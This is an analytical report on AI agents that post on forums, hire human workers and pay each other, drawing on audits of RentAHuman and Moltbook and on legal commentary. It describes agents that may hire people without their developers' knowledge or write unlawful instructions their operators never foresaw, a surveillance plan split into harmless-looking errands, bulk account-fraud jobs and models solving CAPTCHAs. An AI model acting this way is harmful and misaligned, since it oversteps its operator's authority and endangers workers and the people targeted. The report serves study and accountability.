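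The model might refuse to publish an obviously malicious command, but it probably wouldn't refuse a friendly comment on a new post. No single comment would show that the same operator was sending 82 a minute. Riegler made a related point after the Simula report. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, he sees both humans and other bots manipulating the bots on Moltbook.

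Moltbook's experience is consistent with this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts surged and spam doubled when the forum introduced its puzzle. The puzzle did not keep the spam out, though it may not have caused the increase, since Moltbook had also relaxed other rules and many new agents were arriving.

Limits on how often an account could act had large and lasting effects in the same study. Such limits restrict a spammer whether or not the account belongs to an agent. An operator can get around them by opening more accounts, as Zenity Labs did for its own test. To prevent that, Moltbook would have to limit each operator's total activity, but its ownership check is too weak to enforce such a limit.

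## Who posts the jobs on markets where agents hire

RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 as a job market where AI agents hire people, so the label "agent" there describes an employer. Unlike Moltbook's, its public records include evidence of how each job reached the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) used this evidence to estimate how many of the jobs were posted by software.

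A query of the site's public API on 20 February returned 303 bounties, the oldest from 5 February. Each record gave the job's description, price, location, status, number of applications and the poster's account identifier. The API left out hidden and deleted bounties, so the sample may not include every job posted in those two weeks.

### Three routes to the same job board

The identifier begins with a prefix that depends on how the account connected to the site.

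| Route | Prefix | Bounties | Share | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | user_ | 204 | 67.3% | Not reported |
| API key | apikey_ | 52 | 17.2% | 18 |
| MCP | agent_ | 47 | 15.5% | 10 |

Mehta and Deshkumar infer that the server assigns the prefix when an account logs in, so a poster can't type a different one. They count the API and MCP routes together as programmatic, which gives 99 bounties, or 32.7%. They call this a lower bound because software can also post through a web browser, and those posts would carry the web prefix.

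The figure may be a lower bound on automated posting but not on posting by agents, because people and simple scripts can also use the programmatic routes. An MCP connection is better evidence of a language model, since most programs that use MCP are built around one, but the model may only be relaying its operator's words. Agents could therefore have decided to post far fewer than 99 bounties, or more than 99 if many of them used the web page.

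The programmatic share also depends on a few busy accounts. Five of the 28 programmatic accounts posted 49 of their 99 bounties, and one MCP account posted 20. Without that account, the share would fall to 27.9%. Based on the published percentages, the share also fell quickly, from about 39% between 5 and 9 February to 24.3% afterwards.

RentAHuman had a field for the type of poster, but workers could not have used it to find out who was hiring. It was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including, according to the paper, all 99 that came through the programmatic routes. Two of the others were set to "other" and one to "founder". "Human" was probably the default, and most posters left it unchanged. The paper may contain a small error here, because it also lists an account called OmegaAI Bot among the API accounts but describes it as "other".

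The labels had become more varied by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 72 agent or bot labels among 779 listings at that time, but nobody had verified those either.

### Bursts, templates and return addresses

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation besides the route.

Programmatic posts came in bursts. The median gap between consecutive programmatic posts was 240 seconds, compared with 2,021 seconds for web posts, even though there were only half as many programmatic posts in the same period. The busiest MCP account, which used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", had a median gap of 28 seconds between its 20 bounties. As with the fastest comments on Moltbook, this speed suggests that a program sent the text, but a person could have prepared it or asked an assistant for 20 jobs at once.

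Web posts came in bursts too. Thirty-four pairs of consecutive web posts were less than a minute apart, compared with 41 programmatic pairs. If the 204 web posts had arrived at random times, only a few pairs would have been that close. Some people may have pasted the same advertisement several times, or software may have been using the web page. The bursts support the warning that the web prefix doesn't guarantee that a person posted the job.

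Reused wording is weaker evidence. A program compared the titles and found 55 clusters of near-duplicates. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly consider such uniformity inconsistent with "independent manual composition", but a person could also produce it by copying and pasting. They don't compare how often programmatic and web posts reuse wording, so it is unclear whether reuse distinguishes the two.

The most specific sign of automated posting was a web address where workers submitted their results. Thirty-three bounties linked to other sites, and 13 of those bounties came from programmatic accounts. One poster, GroundAssist, asked workers to phone an organisation and submit what they learned to a web address that fed a program. Some of its links used a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that gives a program on a private computer a public address. Others pointed to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer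 uses for itself.

Mehta and Deshkumar treat the GroundAssist jobs as a closed loop in which software posts the task and receives the answer without human review. The tunnel addresses fit that description, but a 127.0.0.1 link would have sent workers to their own machines, so no answer could have come back that way. Such a link suggests that nobody checked the advertisement before it went out, though it could equally have come from a developer who was still testing the system.

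All five of the busiest programmatic accounts showed at least two of the signs, so software probably sent most of their 49 posts. The paper's conclusion goes further and describes the signs as "confirming non-manual origin" for the programmatic bounties generally, although half of those bounties came from accounts it doesn't profile in this way. None of the signs distinguishes an agent from a script. Elsewhere the paper more carefully says that it can't rule out a human operator behind the MCP sessions.

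### Jobs written in an agent's voice

A few bounties looked more like the work of an agent. An MCP account named Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for a robot shell design, specified exact dimensions and camera hole positions, and explained, "I need a body." Another MCP account, named Cursor Agent after a programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that coding assistants may be passing work to people, possibly without their developers' knowledge. A third MCP account, Clawdia, asked for someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

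The paper finds no apparent human review in the Barcelona job, but the job also reads like a friend's joke, and a person who wanted attention for a project could easily write "I need a body". Posing as an AI is good advertising on a site that became famous for jobs from AI. One of the site's first tasks was of this kind. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it.

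Reporting on individual jobs supports this suspicion. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how an agent called Adi offered Reece Rogers of Wired $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, adds Rogers's observation that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies. In such a case, an agent may have sent the messages, but the startup was effectively the employer.

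### Jobs that the coders classed as abusive

Mehta and Deshkumar also studied what the site's employers asked for. Two coders independently read all 303 bounties, marked those relevant to security, and sorted them into six classes of abuse.

| Class | Bounties | What the poster wanted | Median price | Most places in one bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photographs of places, or checks on a person or organisation | $10 | 10 |
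| Credential and account fraud | 8 | New accounts on other companies' services, often in bulk | $13 | 100 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follows and comments | $1 | 500 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Sign-ups to financial platforms through a referral link | $4 | 50 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Someone to represent another person's professional identity | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assistance with one-time passcodes | $60 | 1 |

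(A place is an opening for one worker, and the price is per worker.)

The largest class has the most alarming name, but some of its jobs are among the mildest. Seven of its 12 bounties came from GroundAssist and asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The class also includes the soft drink job in Barcelona and a request for photographs of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that the same method would work for a more sensitive target and that the worker would not know the purpose. At least one job comes close to that, asking a worker to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. But most of the 12 are in this class because of what such jobs could lead to.

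The route used to post a job is a weak indicator of whether the job was abusive. All five referral bounties and three of the five social media bounties came through programmatic routes, while the coders found account fraud and identity proxy on both the web page and the programmatic routes. The paper considers three kinds of culprit: a person using automation, an agent acting in ways its operator did not intend, and an agent tricked by planted instructions. It reports direct evidence only of the first. The evidence for the second is "suggestive" and consists of cases like Cursor Agent and Clawdia. The third did not appear in the data.

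### Seven screening rules and some numbers that disagree

The paper then tests whether simple checks would have caught the abusive jobs. Its seven rules, which look for suspicious wording or combinations of price and size, flagged 52 of the 303 bounties (17.2%). The coders had judged 51 of those 52 abusive.

The rule for bounties offering many places at a low price flagged 35, including the false positive. Another rule flagged 18 that moved contact or payment off the site. The other five rules covered account creation (8 bounties), paid follows (5), shared passwords (4), secrecy or impersonation (2) and login codes (1). Many bounties matched more than one rule.

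This is a favourable test, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 bounties. They argue that this order prevents circularity. It kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but it also meant that they knew which bounties the rules had to catch. They classed two borderline bounties as abusive only after the rules had flagged them. The test also did not count obvious spam as a false positive. A fair estimate would need new bounties, preferably from posters who knew about the rules, since a poster can reword a request or split a large bounty into several small ones to avoid them.

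The screening results also don't match the classes. The rules caught 51 abusive bounties, but the six classes add up to only 35, or 33 if two bounties were counted in both the fraud and identity classes. At least 16 of the 51 must therefore fall outside the classes, and the paper doesn't explain what was wrong with them. The price-and-size rule caught at least four of these. It caught 34 abusive bounties in total, but at most 30 could belong to the classes, because the other five bounties in the classes offered only one place each. About 11% or 17% of the bounties were abusive, depending on which count is right.

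The reported agreement between the coders is also too high. They disagreed on 24 of the 303 bounties when deciding which were relevant to security, so they agreed on 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder flagged about 17% of the bounties, they would agree on about 72% of them by chance, and kappa would be about 0.7. The paper gives 0.86, but with 24 disagreements kappa can't exceed about 0.84, whatever share the coders flagged. A kappa of 0.7 still indicates reasonable agreement, so this error matters less than the missing 16 bounties.

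The abstract gives a median price of $25 per worker for the six kinds of abuse. That median covers all the priced bounties except two jokes at around a million dollars. In four of the six classes, which hold 30 of the 35 bounties, the median was $13 or less, so the typical abusive job was probably cheaper than the abstract suggests.

### Over half a million workers and a few hundred jobs

The number of people offering to work through RentAHuman grew very fast. Becher reports that its founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, had 130 applicants after the first night. The site reported 539,000 registered workers when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, and more than 590,000 by 11 March. Growth then slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gave the platform's figure as more than 776,000 in July, and the home page listed over 787,000 profiles in early December.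 All of these are the company's own counts. Anyone can sign up for free, so they are a better measure of curiosity about the site than of the size of its workforce.

The number of jobs is harder to establish. On the day of the audit, the home page showed 12,049 "total bounties", about forty times the 303 records the API returned. Mehta and Deshkumar found that those records offered exactly 12,049 places for workers. They suggest that the home page counted places across the site's whole history, but the exact match is more simply explained if it counted only the places in the 303 records. If so, one advertisement for 500 followers would have counted as 500 bounties.

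Becher's figure of 11,300 "active bounties" in March may have the same origin. Becher divides the number of workers by this figure and concludes that people outnumbered tasks nearly 50 to 1. If 11,300 was a count of places, workers outnumbered separate jobs by far more. In the February data, only 168 bounties were still open, or one for about every 3,200 registered workers.

Most of the jobs could be done at a computer or on a phone, although the site advertised human bodies for AI. The paper reports that 91.7% of tasks allowed remote work and that the 14 on-site bounties made up the other 8.3%. These percentages probably describe the 168 open bounties, since 14 is 8.3% of 168 but only 4.6% of 303.

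Very few of the 12,049 places had a worker. The paper's table gives an overall fill rate of 0.8%, with 1.1% for web bounties, 0.4% for API bounties and 0.3% for MCP bounties. The text gives 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. It also gives 295 (97.4%) as the number of bounties that were at least partly filled, which can't be right because 168 were open and another 50 were cancelled. The fill rate was therefore between 0.8% and 2.4%.

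Mass campaigns pull this rate down, since one unfilled advertisement for 500 followers outweighs hundreds of single jobs. The site does better when bounties are counted instead of places: 39 were "assigned", nine were partly filled and 37 were completed, together 28% of the total. However, 35 of the 37 completed bounties showed no filled places. The posters may have closed them without hiring anyone, hired people elsewhere, or taken free work from applicants.

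The paper gives two totals for the applications people submitted, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The lower total is more likely to be correct because it equals the sum of the three routes and matches the published conversion rates. Even that total is about a hundred applications for each filled place, if 295 places were filled.

Tani told reporters that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, according to Becher. That figure may include direct bookings, which never appear as public bounties. There is no independent record to check it against. Even if every job went to a different person, fewer than 1% of the registered workers had completed one.

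The company's early income is also weak evidence of demand from agents. Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed the company, has a profile on its website, *RentAHuman*, that includes Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions. Becher mentions only one subscription, a $9.99 monthly fee for verified accounts, and says that employers paid none. About 2,000 subscribers could account for the whole sum, so it may have come mainly from people hoping to be hired.

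By December 2026 RentAHuman invited visitors to "hire humans for any task". Its home page offered user testing, data collection and advertising signs on busy corners, with the option of letting an agent choose the worker. Agents could still connect through the API or MCP. The company's Y Combinator profile describes work for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with a laundromat run by an AI. This may be a sounder business than the original idea, but it makes the site more like an ordinary job market, where the customer is a company and the agent, if there is one, handles the hiring.

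Two rival markets had almost no jobs. YeckehZaare's searches on 31 May found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. A check in August found none on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans.

### Markets where agents hire agents

Much less is known about ClawTasks. BestHub's *Clawdbot Evolves*, a republished summary from the time of the launch, describes how it worked. Agents joined through a skill file, as on Moltbook, and jobs paid in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. An agent that took a job had to deposit 10% of the reward, and it lost the deposit if the employer rejected the work or time ran out. Employers could give a job to the first taker, choose among proposals, or hold a contest with a measurable goal, such as 1,000 likes.

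The deposit gave workers a reason to finish, but anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet could pay it, so paying it didn't show that a worker was an agent. According to BestHub, some observers were already asking whether the agents really worked or only ran prewritten scripts.

The paid market may have been very short-lived. StartClaw, an unofficial guide to ClawTasks, notes that by 7 February 2026 the site described itself as open to free tasks only. StartClaw planned a dashboard of completed jobs and earnings but had no figures. Xu and colleagues describe the market without measuring it. There is no reliable count of ClawTasks' members, jobs or payments, so the number of agents that hired other agents there is unknown. There is also no dependable evidence on whether paid tasks returned or whether the site was still in use in late 2026.

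More information is available about other markets, mostly from the markets themselves. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*, the page for a similar service of the same name, describes a human employer hiring an agent as the "primary" arrangement and an agent hiring an agent as "supported". Virtuals, a cryptocurrency project, reported 1.77 million completed jobs and $470 million in what it calls agent GDP by February 2026. Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* points out that these numbers are self-reported and, without detail on the jobs, could include internal testing. On Virtuals, an evaluator approves each job before payment is released, but the evaluator is only a blockchain address, and the system doesn't check who or what controls it.

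The cryptocurrency exchange OKX also entered this business. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported on 30 June that OKX's market would let agents hire each other and settle payments by themselves. This was an announcement, so it doesn't show how many agents went on to use the market.

Public registers of agents have the same weakness as Moltbook's counter. ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity and a reputation on a blockchain, received more than 170,000 registrations in its first few months. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found a large gap between registrations and deployed agents. The standard includes a separate register for independent checks of agents' performance, but the study found no confirmed use of it on the main networks.

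### Counting payments instead of accounts

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether payments, which cost money, are better evidence of working agents than registrations are. It studied x402, a system through which agents can buy data and computing services. When an agent requests something, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent signs an authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

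Between September 2025 and June 2026, x402 handled 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Because the payer owes no fee, someone with two wallets can send the same money back and forth millions of times. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all these payments came to only about $356,000, which facilitators paid.

To find payments of this kind, the researchers traced where wallets got their money and grouped those with a common source. They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group that was not fully closed. These payments aren't evidence of independent customers, but they need not be fraudulent, since a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern.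 The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify.

The true value of independent trade lies somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in the system's main catalogue, and the upper figure is the most that remains after excluding provably fictitious trade.

Ling and colleagues could not rely on the usual signs of fake trading, such as regular timing and identical small amounts, because an honest agent that buys the same data every hour produces them too. Tracing the payments avoids this problem but still doesn't identify the buyer, because a person's script can sign the same authorisation as an agent and send the seller the same 32 cents.

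## What hired workers must prove, and who is answerable for the job

A company that sells data for 32 cents loses little if it can't tell whether an agent or a person's script paid. Someone who takes a job on RentAHuman risks more, because the work may involve going to an address, showing identification or posting from a personal account for an unknown employer. In September 2026, the Association for Computing Machinery published YeckehZaare's audit, which examined how much employers ask workers for.

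Searches on 31 May 2026 returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised a task for a worker, and the rest were mostly promotional posts or offers of services. Two coders separately read every listing and noted which of 13 requirements it contained, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Requirement | Listings | Share of 779 |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 450 | 57.8% |
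| Action in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
| Photo | 289 | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 241 | 30.9% |
| Link | 231 | 29.7% |
| Video | 207 | 26.6% |
| Use of an account on another service | 190 | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | 158 | 20.3% |
| Repeated checks | 151 | 19.4% |
| Public post | 123 | 15.8% |
| Proof of location | 83 | 10.7% |
| Purchase, receipt or balance | 80 | 10.3% |
| Phone call or text | 43 | 5.5% |

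These figures describe what employers requested, not what workers handed over. More than half of the 779 listings already had the status "cancelled". The coders also didn't separate proof from the task, so if a job was to photograph a shop, the photo counted as a proof requirement. "Proof of identity" covers anything that identifies the individual worker, not only a passport.

YeckehZaare scored each listing's requirements from 0 to 5. The score starts with the most exposing requirement: 2 for a photo, 3 for a video or public post, and 4 for proof of identity or repeated checks. A listing gains one point for requiring more than one kind of evidence, another for combining physical action with proof or repeated checks, and another for public posting or account use, up to a maximum of 5. In total, 438 listings (56.2%) scored 4 or 5, which YeckehZaare calls "severe".

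That word is too strong for some of them. A job to photograph a shop and describe it in a few lines starts at 2 and reaches 4, with one point added for the second kind of evidence and another for the visit. No workers helped to set the scale, a limitation noted in the audit, and the 438 listings contain 154 different combinations of requirements, so the shares for single requirements are more informative.

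Workers would struggle to screen out the more intrusive jobs automatically. A set of keyword rules found only 10.4% of the listings that the coders judged to require proof of identity. There is no good evidence that workers avoided demanding jobs. Listings with higher scores drew slightly fewer applications per place, but the difference disappeared when YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public.

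### Listings labelled as an agent's

The audit also compared 72 listings from employers labelled as agents or bots with 676 from employers labelled as human, leaving out 31 labelled "other". Of the agent-labelled listings, 54 (75.0%) required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 374 (55.3%) of the human-labelled ones. The shares scoring 4 or 5 were almost the same, at 58.3% for agent-labelled listings and 55.9% for human-labelled ones.

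YeckehZaare hypothesizes that agents request more physical work, and leaves this for a new study to test. The hypothesis makes sense because agents can't do physical work themselves, but caution is justified.

The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 display names, and the published totals imply that one name accounted for half of them. The same name also appeared on 13 human-labelled listings. Repeated checks were required in 38.9% of agent-labelled listings and 17.3% of human-labelled ones. Without that name, the shares were 8.3% and 16.6%, so the difference reversed. The higher rate among agent-labelled listings may therefore reflect one employer's practice rather than a general tendency of agents. The combined measure was more robust, and its gap widened when the audit removed the name.

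However, YeckehZaare chose the combined measure after seeing the data. Thirteen requirements can form 286 sets of three, and someone who has seen the results can pick a set that shows a difference. The reported probability of 0.0067 that chance would produce such a gap is valid only if the set was chosen without regard to the results.

The choice of requirements is also odd, because proof of location was less common in agent-labelled listings (2.8%) than in human-labelled ones (11.7%). All 54 agent-labelled listings that met the combined measure required physical action, so the other two requirements added nothing to that group's total. The gap between the groups is wider for physical action alone (75.0% of agent-labelled listings against 44.7% of human-labelled ones) than for the combined measure.

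Much of the gap may come from the type of work. Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings but only 7.8% of the human-labelled ones, and all 30 met the measure. Without fieldwork, 24 of the remaining 42 agent-labelled listings met it, or 57%. The published totals put the same share for human-labelled listings between 52% and 60%, so the difference outside fieldwork could be close to zero. A comparison within job categories still found a higher share among agent-labelled listings, but its margin of error included no difference. Agents may be more likely than people to need fieldwork done, but 20 names are too few to show it.

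Even a firm result would describe only the listings' labels, which nobody had verified. Mehta and Deshkumar found in February that jobs posted through programmatic channels could still be labelled "human". Agents may therefore have posted some of the 676 listings labelled "human", and people who liked the "agent" label may have posted some of the 72 that carried it.

### What workers can find out about the employer

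Nearly a third of the listings required workers to identify themselves, but workers have no reliable way to learn what is hiring them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site's home page in December 2026, describes four steps, all addressed to the employer. The employer sets the task and the proof, checks whether the worker's profile is verified, reviews the evidence, and releases the payment that the platform has held in escrow. The page describes no way for a worker to check the employer.

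The platform also screens workers by country. Mohsen Kazempour, an Iranian lawyer, signed up on the site for a July 2026 commentary in JURIST and learned during registration that bounties were not available in his country. The site cited no specific law.

Some of this imbalance is ordinary. An employer who pays a stranger for a photograph needs evidence that the stranger took it, and money in escrow gives the worker some assurance. But escrow doesn't help the worker find out what the photograph is for or who will decide whether it is good enough. Becher writes that workers upload a photo with a verified time or location, and the agent reviews it and triggers the payment by approving it. According to the home page, the reviewer can also be a person. A worker who finds the shop closed can't tell whether anyone will read their explanation.

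### Two days without earnings, and a disputed payment

Reece Rogers, the Wired reporter who had posted on Moltbook as an agent, tried working for agents in February 2026. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers asked for $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, and heard nothing that afternoon. He cut his rate to $5 and still had no offers, so he began applying for bounties.

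Rogers got no reply about the first job, which paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. The second was the $110 flower delivery to Anthropic, and the agent Adi accepted him for it almost at once. He stopped answering when he realised that he would be promoting an AI startup. Adi sent ten messages within a day, some only 30 minutes apart, and then wrote to his work email. The 30-minute gaps match the default interval of OpenClaw's heartbeat, but any program on a timer could have sent the messages.

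The last job was putting up Valentine's Day flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder, Rogers took a cab to collect them, and his contact changed the meeting place during the ride. When he reached the new address, he was told to come back in the afternoon because the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days. All three jobs were advertising for AI startups.

This was one worker's experience in the site's first weeks, and Rogers turned down the best-paid job, so it doesn't show that employers there refuse to pay. It is better evidence that the employers were startups looking for publicity. Such an employer is easy to identify because the job is pointless unless people learn the company's name.

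Payment can be disputed even after a worker finishes a job, as happened in March. Futurism reported that the content creator Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez spent two days freeing a lobster and filming its return to the sea for a bot called Klawfman. The bot wrote that RentAHuman had released $270 from escrow, but Alvarez said he had not received it. Klawfman's human handlers said they had sent the money and suggested that the platform might be at fault, since it "barely works for human users". It is unclear from these accounts where the money went. Because people were running the bot, Alvarez at least had someone to complain to.

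### The case that existing law reaches the operator

An AI agent can't own money, owe wages or go to prison, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. In JURIST, Kazempour writes that the other party to the worker's contract could be the platform, the agent's developer or whichever company holds the account. RentAHuman describes agents as "hiring" people, but that doesn't show which of the three intended to be bound by the contract.

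Lawyers who think existing law can settle who is answerable look first to the operator. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, already covers contracts that software makes without human review. Such a contract can be binding if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An operator therefore can't avoid paying for a job merely because no person saw the advertisement.

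The worker would still have to show that the agent's action was attributable to the operator. Courts could look at the instructions, permissions and credentials the operator gave the agent, and at what the operator's conduct led the worker to believe. Connecting an agent to a hiring site and giving it money would probably count heavily against an operator who denied authorising it to hire.

An operator may also become answerable for a job by approving it afterward. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* discusses ratification, in which someone accepts an action that went beyond an agent's authority and becomes bound by it. By that reasoning, an operator who keeps and uses a worker's photographs would find it hard to deny responsibility for the job.

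The clearest rule on liability for harm is a California statute passed in 2025. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make every operator liable. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame others for part of it.

A worker might also have a claim against the agent's developer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a plaintiff could call an agent defectively designed if it lacked adequate guardrails or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Such a claim would be useful when the operator has no money or has disappeared, but courts are still working out how product liability applies to such software.

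An operator who deliberately uses workers to commit a crime can be criminally liable. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains the English doctrine of innocent agency. If a planner uses someone who doesn't know the facts that make an act criminal, the planner counts as the main offender. Using an AI as an intermediary does not make the planner's intention any less criminal.

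### The case that hidden operators leave a gap

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that AI agents that hire people create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody is responsible. He considers several kinds of participant in five scenarios, including an agent that pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means, an anonymous user, and a team of agents that hire one another as well as people. By Help Net Security's count, only one of the 20 combinations of participant and scenario leads directly to criminal liability, that of a user who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the participant knew or intended, and the remaining nine produce no liability.

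Each of those nine combinations concerns one participant, and somebody else in the same scenario may still be guilty, so they don't show how often nobody would be answerable. The law also hasn't always failed when a participant escapes liability, since a worker who was deceived into helping with a crime should usually go free.

Kazempour gives a more concrete example in JURIST. Someone asks an agent to find out a particular person's daily movements. The agent hires one worker to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address the target visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked somewhere at night. Each errand looks harmless, and none of the workers sees the whole plan.

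The operator in this example intended the surveillance, so the main difficulty is finding that person. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* points out that a worker's client may be an agent set up by an anonymous developer, running in another country and paying in cryptocurrency. Baker McKenzie reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have warned more generally, in official guidance, that responsibility for agents' decisions can be difficult to trace.

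How well an operator can hide on RentAHuman probably depends on the payment method. In March, Becher listed cryptocurrency, the card processor Stripe and platform credits as ways to pay workers. By July, Kazempour found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. If employers also have to pay that way, a bank or card company should have a name that investigators can request but workers can't see. Investigators may be unable to trace a cryptocurrency wallet to a name.

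A different problem arises when investigators know who the operator is but can't show that the operator meant any harm. Criminal guilt usually requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, and civil claims often require that the harm was foreseeable. But an operator might ask for something lawful, and the agent might write an unlawful instruction that the operator never saw or expected. Kazempour argues that this gap is new because earlier tools did not routinely produce instructions their users could not foresee. The gap is narrower than the example suggests, because an operator who gave an agent money and no limits might still be reckless or negligent.

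Uncertainty about who wrote a job could also let an employer type an unlawful one by hand and blame an agent. California's statute should defeat that excuse in a lawsuit there, but a criminal court would still need evidence of what the person intended. The site's record of a programmatic connection wouldn't prove that an agent wrote the job, because people can connect that way too. The agent's instruction files might help, but the operator can rewrite them.

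Krook proposes making users and workers liable without proof of intent when a risk is common knowledge, with separate offences for developers. This would help when an agent gives instructions its user didn't foresee, because prosecutors would no longer need to prove what the user intended. Such liability is harder to justify for workers, who see only their own errand and can't check who ordered it. Some requests may be obviously dangerous, such as following a named person, but most tasks in Kazempour's surveillance plan would not look dangerous to the workers doing them.

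### The platform, unpaid work and injuries

The platform is the only party that every worker can identify. It holds the payment and, according to Becher, takes a cut of each completed bounty. Workers would naturally complain to it about missing money, but its legal duties may depend on its terms of service. Kim (2026) expects terms that companies write themselves to be the most common form of AI regulation in the near future, because courts and legislators have not decided who is responsible when agents cause harm.

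Terms written by a platform are likely to protect it. For example, AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, which cover the rival market Claw Earn, state that the company is not responsible for disputes arising from a payment provider's services. Under a clause like that, the employer could tell a worker in Alvarez's position that the payment had gone out, and the platform could say that the problem lay with the payment company. Few people would sue over $270, and fewer over flyers at 50 cents each, even if the law favored them.

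An injury could cost far more. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who the employer is when an agent sends a worker to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. Mixon is managing attorney at a California appeal court, but the article is personal commentary, not a ruling.

Who is answerable for a job may depend on whether the worker counts as an employee. Courts have disagreed about the status of drivers who find work through apps. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", who must receive the minimum wage. A main reason was Uber's close control over their routes, prices and use of the app. In January 2026, an Amsterdam appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. In JURIST, Kazempour argues that agents strengthen the case for treating workers as employees, because the more exactly software specifies a job, the less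 room a worker has for judgement.

The argument fits some RentAHuman jobs better than others. Repeated checks, which about a fifth of the audited listings required, resemble supervision. A single photograph taken to exact instructions may be closer to an ordinary order for a product. Workers on the site can also set their own hourly rates, which Uber's drivers could not do. A worker who won the argument about status would still need to establish which person or company was the employer.

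For that purpose, the operator's name is more useful than proof that the employer is an agent. A named company can owe wages or compensation whether an employee or an agent wrote the advertisement. If the operator is anonymous, an injured worker has nobody to claim against, even when the employer is confirmed to be an agent. But knowing that an agent wrote the advertisement could help before the work starts. Mixon's other example is an agent that sends a stranger into an occupied apartment. A worker who knew that software had arranged the visit would have reason to ask whether any person had agreed to it.

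## A formal test for whether a participant is an agent

A worker can't tell whether an agent wrote a job advertisement, and Moltbook's server can't detect whether an agent wrote a post. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a test that a website could give participants before admitting them as agents. They named it aCAPTCHA, for "Agent CAPTCHA", because it reverses the test many websites use to keep automated programs out.

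### How the ordinary CAPTCHA lost its basis

A CAPTCHA asks a visitor to do a task, such as reading distorted letters, that is "believed to be relatively easy for humans but difficult for robots" (*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a 2019 draft from the web standards body W3C). Computer scientists set out the principle formally in 2003. A visitor who succeeds is probably a person, but only as long as no program can do the task.

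By 2019 that belief was out of date. Researchers had used machine learning to break image CAPTCHAs in 2016 and text CAPTCHAs in 2017. According to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), bots solved the puzzles with 85 to 100% accuracy, while people scored 50 to 85%. The bots were much faster on every type except one image puzzle, where the times were about equal.

General-purpose agents can now solve many of these puzzles too, though their results vary widely. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, including all the text puzzles, but only 55.5% of those that required clicking icons in order. Three of the other models averaged about 20% or less. These scores come from uncluttered pages that checked only the final answer, and results were worse under more realistic conditions.

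Many websites have stopped relying on puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 instead gives each visitor a risk score based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports finding it on 67% of the sites where one of four major CAPTCHA services was detected. The researchers also tested seven companies that solve CAPTCHAs, usually for a few dollars per thousand. The companies passed the puzzle-based tests 100% of the time but reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time.

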